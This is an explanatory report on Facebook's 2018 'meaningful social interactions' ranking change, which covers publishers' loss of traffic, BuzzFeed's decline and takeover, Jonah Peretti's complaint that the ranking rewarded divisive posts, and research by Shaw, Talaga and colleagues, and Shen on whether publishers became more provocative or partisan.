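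Direct visits do not depend on how another company ranks posts. Email newsletters also let a publisher reach its readers whatever Facebook does. Subscriptions protect income as well as traffic, as the newspapers in the Reuters Institute's study found. All three work best for a publication that readers already know by name and want to return to. LittleThings' readers mostly came across its stories while scrolling through Facebook. "For our audience, there's not another platform right now," Tibbits told Digiday.

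RockYou's experience shows how hard it was to build an audience from nothing. Its chief executive, Lisa Marino, had seen annual revenue from one social game fall from $50 million to $15 million after Facebook demoted games, and she resolved not to rely on a single platform. But Vocally, a site for young women that RockYou launched in November 2017, attracted too few visitors for Comscore to measure. RockYou paused it after seven months, and its editor-in-chief said the company could not get distribution for its articles.

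Relying on search traffic is also risky, because Google can change how it presents results just as Facebook can change its feed. Rijo (2026), in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions as Google AI Overviews*, reported that the owner of People magazine and Allrecipes lost 26% of its core web sessions as Google expanded AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. The company's digital advertising revenue fell by only 8%, and licensing revenue, which did not depend on visits, cushioned the loss by rising 49% to $52.7 million.

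### BuzzFeed after 2018

BuzzFeed was far larger than LittleThings and took much longer to decline. Investors had valued it at $1.7 billion in 2016. In a 2018 interview recounted by the Columbia Journalism Review, Jonah Peretti said that Facebook's changes would affect BuzzFeed News less than other parts of the company. BuzzFeed began cutting 15% of its staff in January 2019, and the news division kept losing money.

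In 2021 BuzzFeed listed on the stock market by merging with a blank-check company, a shell created to take another business public. As part of the deal, it borrowed heavily and bought the publisher Complex Networks for about $300 million. It lost $201.3 million in 2022, according to Poynter, and in April 2023 it closed BuzzFeed News and laid off about 180 people across the company.

Peretti blamed both the platforms and himself. He told staff that he had overinvested in the news division because he loved its work, and that this made him "slow to accept that the big platforms wouldn't provide the distribution or financial support" it needed. He also regretted not holding the company to higher standards of profitability, TheWrap's *BuzzFeed News Shuttering Amid 15% Company-Wide Layoffs* reported. Later that year, after quarterly advertising revenue fell 35%, he told investors that platforms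 were sending fewer visitors because they favoured their own vertical video, according to AdExchanger's *BuzzFeed's Struggles Continue As It Banks On Gen AI And Long-Form Video*.

The 2018 change weakened the model BuzzFeed had grown on, but it was at most a distant cause of the company's later troubles. BuzzFeed took on its largest debts three years later, when the risk of relying on Facebook was well known. Axios' *Byron Allen strikes deal to buy controlling stake in BuzzFeed* (2026) dates the serious pressure on the company to its 2021 listing and reports that BuzzFeed later sold Complex and other assets to help repay its debts.

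BuzzFeed eventually reduced its dependence on Facebook and Google. By the third quarter of 2025, 63% of traffic to BuzzFeed.com came from direct visits, links within the company's own properties and its app, according to PPC Land (2025). Revenue still fell 17% that quarter. A higher share of direct traffic does not necessarily mean more direct visits, since the share also rises when visits from search and social networks fall.

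In March 2026 BuzzFeed warned of "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business. According to Bloomberg Government's *BuzzFeed Explores Strategic Options to Stave Off Insolvency* (2026), its finance chief, Matt Omer, blamed "legacy commitments" burdening the company. In May the media entrepreneur Byron Allen bought a controlling stake for $120 million, only $20 million of it in cash at closing, and replaced Peretti as chief executive. Peretti stayed to run a new unit, BuzzFeed AI.

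Byron Allen cut about 180 jobs at BuzzFeed in July, roughly 35% of the staff. Management told employees that the company needed the cuts to become profitable, according to Katz (2026), in *BuzzFeed to Lay Off 35% of Workforce After Byron Allen Takeover*. PPC Land (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue fell 21.8% from a year earlier, though the company had reduced its debt from $58.4 million to $34.5 million since December. BuzzFeed then lost $18.7 million in the third quarter, and its shares fell to 50 cents on 5 November, according to The A.V. Club's *Embracing AI didn't do BuzzFeed's financials any favors*. Allen now plans to turn the company into a free streaming service.

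## Peretti's complaint and the shift toward provocative posts

In 2018 BuzzFeed had a problem with which of its posts did well on Facebook, as well as with how much traffic it got. That autumn Jonah Peretti emailed a senior Facebook official to say that publishers' most divisive posts were going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments on Facebook. Many commenters criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. Meanwhile BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience.

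Peretti blamed the MSI ranking. He wrote that it also favoured "fad/junky science", "extremely disturbing news" and gross images, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Only extracts of the email are public, and Hagey and Horwitz found them quoted in internal Facebook documents.

Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook and wanted its reach back. He was also generalising from his own company's numbers and what he had noticed about other publishers' posts. But the email made BuzzFeed look bad, because in it Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt pushed to make worse posts and used one of BuzzFeed's biggest successes as the example.

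### How provocation could pay

The incentive Peretti described reinforces itself. A publisher posts something people want to argue about, and the first readers comment. The ranking algorithm then predicts that similar users will comment too, so it places the post higher in more feeds, where it gets more comments. The publisher's staff see the post at the top of their figures and commission more like it. An article that people enjoy but don't comment on drops down the feed, so staff have less reason to commission similar ones.

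At Facebook's point values for early 2018, 16,000 "significant" comments counted as much as 480,000 likes, before any reduction for interactions between strangers. Facebook had begun demoting engagement bait in December 2017, but the demotion applied to posts requesting comments. Provocative articles could still benefit from the point values because they can get thousands of comments without a request.

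A change in ranking can alter what users see even if publishers change nothing. Suppose an outlet publishes 90 calm posts and 10 provocative ones, and each reaches 1,000 people. The provocative posts get 10% of the outlet's views. If a new ranking halves the reach of the calm posts and quadruples the reach of the provocative ones, those same 10 posts get 47% of the views. Counts of popular posts therefore can't show that publishers became more provocative without evidence about what they published.

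### What Facebook's staff found

Facebook's data scientists cited Peretti's complaint in a memo and wrote that the company's approach had caused "unhealthy side effects" in political posts, news and other important public content. One of them later called this "an increasing liability". The data scientists put much of the blame on the weight given to reshares, where they found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent".

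In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist wrote internally that publishers and political operatives had told the company they "rely more on negativity and sensationalism for distribution" because of the recent changes. Political parties in several countries made the same complaint, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These are the publishers' and parties' own accounts, and the extracts that Hagey and Horwitz published include no count of publishers' posts before and after the change.

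Haugen's lawyers used the documents in complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) reported that the lawyers accused the company of "material misrepresentations and omissions" in its statements to investors. According to Gizmodo Australia, one complaint cited an internal document that said the MSI approach had made misinformation and hate speech worse, and linked this to the negative comments that content attracted. The lawyers chose their quotations to support a case against Facebook.

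Angry reactions received the most attention. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that a Facebook employee had asked whether counting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". It also reported that Facebook's data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news (summarised in Nieman Lab, 2021).

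The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "angry" was the least used emoji reaction. People chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often, so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook's formula singled out anger, but the totals do not show which posts benefited. Angry reactions were concentrated on political posts, so they could matter a great deal to a political publisher while having little effect on the feed as a whole.

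### Whether provocative posts spread further

A year after the change, the analytics firm NewsWhip found that divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns were prominent among the most popular articles on Facebook. "Angry" was the most common reaction to political stories. Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019). Left-leaning outlets also provoked anger. Occupy Democrats drew the second-highest number of angry reactions of any Page in the second quarter of 2019, Nieman Lab later reported.

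Stories that had nothing to do with politics could also reach a large audience. The most-shared story of early 2019 was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be in the Waco, Texas, area. Its headline used the phrase "In Our Area" without naming Waco, which probably led many people elsewhere to share it as a warning to their neighbours.

Nieman Lab cautioned that such stories might have become popular without help from the algorithm. Hyper-political publishers were already skilled at making readers angry in 2017, before MSI existed. A list of popular stories from 2019 cannot show how much of their popularity came from the ranking and how much from the news itself.

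Shaw, an economist at the London School of Economics, provides a stronger test in a draft paper, *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (2025). Shaw uses Facebook's own counts of views and shares for more than 811,000 articles from 35 leading American news outlets between January 2017 and January 2019. A language model rated a sample of headlines for divisiveness on a scale from 1 to 10, and Shaw trained a second model on those ratings to score the rest.

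Divisive headlines already got more shares before the update, and the advantage grew afterwards. Shaw's estimates imply that it grew by about 40% for an outlet at the bottom of the reliability scale and by about 29% for one in the middle. They also imply a much smaller rise, about 6% over nine months, in the average divisiveness of the articles people shared. The three-month estimate of that rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shaw advises more caution with the divisiveness results than with the others, because the model may have rated some headlines incorrectly.

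The finding on reliability is firmer. After the update, shares rose by about a fifth for outlets that the public rated as less reliable than about the level of USA Today, and fell by about a fifth for outlets above that level. Visits to the outlets' websites did not shift in a similar way, which suggests that the cause lay within Facebook. Facebook's new preference for trusted sources should, if anything, have helped the more reliable outlets, but Shaw argues that it was aimed at fringe sites and had little effect on the mainstream outlets in the sample.

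Shaw and Peretti offer different explanations, but both mechanisms could reward divisive posts. Peretti described strangers quarrelling under a post. Shaw points to the greater weight the ranking gave to close connections, who tend to share a user's politics. Someone who expects a post to reach mostly like-minded friends is less likely to be challenged for sharing something doubtful or partisan and can expect more approval. Consistent with this, users became more likely to share articles from outlets that matched their politics, even when counting only the articles they saw.

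Another large study seems to contradict the idea that negative posts attract more engagement. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined just over six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in the United States and five European countries. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no significant difference in shares. Among political posts, negative ones received 18% fewer comments. Only about one post in eight was negative.

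This does not refute Peretti, for two reasons. First, Talaga and colleagues studied negative posts, which are not necessarily divisive. Their definition covers grim events as well as hostile language, so it includes a plain report of a disaster that nobody disputes, while BuzzFeed's list about white people might not have counted as negative. Second, their data run from January 2020 to April 2024, with no earlier baseline to show whether publishers had changed, and for part of that time Facebook was reducing the influence of comments and shares on political posts.

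The average also hides differences between outlets, as negative posts drew more engagement at some and less at others. The researchers had to combine all the emoji reactions into one total, so a larger fall in likes could have masked a rise in angry reactions.

Research described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news* found that, by contrast, people were more likely to share negative articles, and that this tendency was much stronger on Facebook than on Twitter. The researchers suggested that the gap came from differences between the two networks' users, and perhaps between their algorithms. They studied the links that users shared, while Talaga and colleagues counted responses to posts on the outlets' own Pages. Negative stories could do poorly on a newspaper's Page and still be shared widely between friends, which the 2018 ranking favoured.

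### What publishers changed

TgCom24, the news service of the Italian broadcaster Mediaset, adapted its posts to the change. Stefano Ventura, who ran its news products, told the Reuters Institute that it had set up a new social media unit and was making more use of "interactive posting", which meant choosing stories whose subject or style would "encourage an intense debate between users". He said these posts greatly increased interactions, which seemed to be the main element in the algorithm. Mediaset's websites also began linking to each other on Facebook to offset the effect of the change.

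TgCom24's interactions rose, but Italy was in a general election campaign in early 2018, which would have given the outlet's readers more to argue about anyway. Ventura's description is still direct evidence that an editor inferred what the ranking favored and deliberately chose stories to match. However, an intense debate is not necessarily hostile, and Facebook's own presenters had advised publishers to post articles that start conversations.

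Few of the other eleven outlets in that study responded the same way. La Repubblica deliberately changed its strategy and posted more often. The Times, Helsingin Sanomat and Süddeutsche Zeitung, which all focus on selling subscriptions, made no significant changes. LCI began to reconsider what, if anything, it should give Facebook. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that, after years of shifting policies, the 2018 change finally convinced them they could not rely on Facebook for traffic. That probably gave their publications less reason to write for the feed.

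An Australian study examined one month of Facebook posts from 2018 by the public broadcaster ABC News and the commercial site news.com.au. The outlets' provocative posts consistently drew many responses, according to conference notes on Snurb.info. Facebook's algorithms often moved particularly provocative comments to the top of the discussion under a post. According to the notes, deliberately controversial posting also occurs outside Australia. Because the study covered only one month, it cannot show whether either outlet had become more provocative since the ranking changed.

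### Facebook's replies and corrections

"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz. He said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Peretti had made a narrower complaint, about what publishers had a reason to post.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to Peretti's point. He said that with any optimisation "there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited", and that the company had an integrity team to find and limit the abuse.

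That team proposed several fixes. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The team then turned to downstream MSI, the boost for posts expected to do well along chains of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

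Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the measure Facebook had adopted in 2018. Without the extension, political news could lose this boost while a celebrity scandal or a list about race might keep it, depending on how Facebook classified the post.

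Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry reaction and eventually set it to zero. Nieman Lab reported that Facebook's data scientists found users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This change left the much larger weight on comments in place. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues' index of the leaked documents, includes launch notes for both the anger change and the downstream change.

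Facebook's systems could halve the ranking score of a post they classified as bad, but this safeguard also failed for some posts. Most of the demoted posts dropped too low in the feed to be seen, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. On 19 July 2022 the company announced that it had made a change of this kind, which let researchers see whether publishers would respond.

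### A test of what newspapers wrote

*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compares the headlines that newspapers used for the same article in print and online. Print headlines are a useful baseline because Facebook's ranking does not affect how many people see them. If newspapers had been rewriting online headlines to suit the feed, the two versions should have become more similar once Facebook stopped rewarding the practice.

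Shen, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, matched articles from eleven large American newspapers and linked them to the papers' Facebook posts. The measure of slant scores phrases by whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress are more likely to use them. A separate language model scored each headline's sentiment, from negative to positive. The main analysis estimates this relationship:

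Gap between online and print slant = outlet effect + date effect + *b*₀ × print slant + *b*₁ × print slant (after 19 July 2022 only)

The gap and print slant are both absolute values, so left and right leanings count the same. Print slant stands for how political the story is. In the three weeks before the announcement, each extra point of print slant was associated with a gap 0.71 points larger. In the three weeks after, that increase was 0.41 points, about 43% smaller. The gap in sentiment did not detectably change.

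Several checks support the view that editors were responding to Facebook. Average views per post fell by about 27% after the announcement, but engagement per view barely changed, so readers' tastes had probably stayed the same. The newspapers posted as often as before. Shen also ran the analysis on dates when Facebook had announced nothing and found no effect.

This is the best evidence that Facebook's ranking changed what publishers wrote, but it measures partisan wording, which is not the same as provocation. In one of Shen's examples, the New York Times used the headline "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" online, while the print headline had "Dismantling the Care Act". The online version scores as strongly Democratic and the print version as neutral, though "dismantling" is arguably the harsher word. Publishers may also use a law's full name online to appear in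 search results.

The headlines also did not clearly become milder. Shen describes the newspapers as moderating their framing, but another regression in the paper suggests a narrower change. After the announcement, stories with more partisan print headlines got more partisan online headlines, relative to other stories on the same day. The newspapers seem to have done less rewriting for Facebook and kept closer to their print wording, whatever its slant.

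Shen also modeled how readers, the algorithm and newspapers respond to each other, and estimates that before mid-2022 Facebook's algorithm roughly tripled the return to slanted posts compared with readers' own preferences. In simulations, removing the algorithm's direct boost to slant eliminates about 90% of the removable extra slant, while removing the weight on predicted engagement, the part of the ranking closest to MSI, eliminates only about 16%. If the model is right, Facebook influenced how newspapers wrote their headlines, but mostly through a different mechanism from the one Peretti described.
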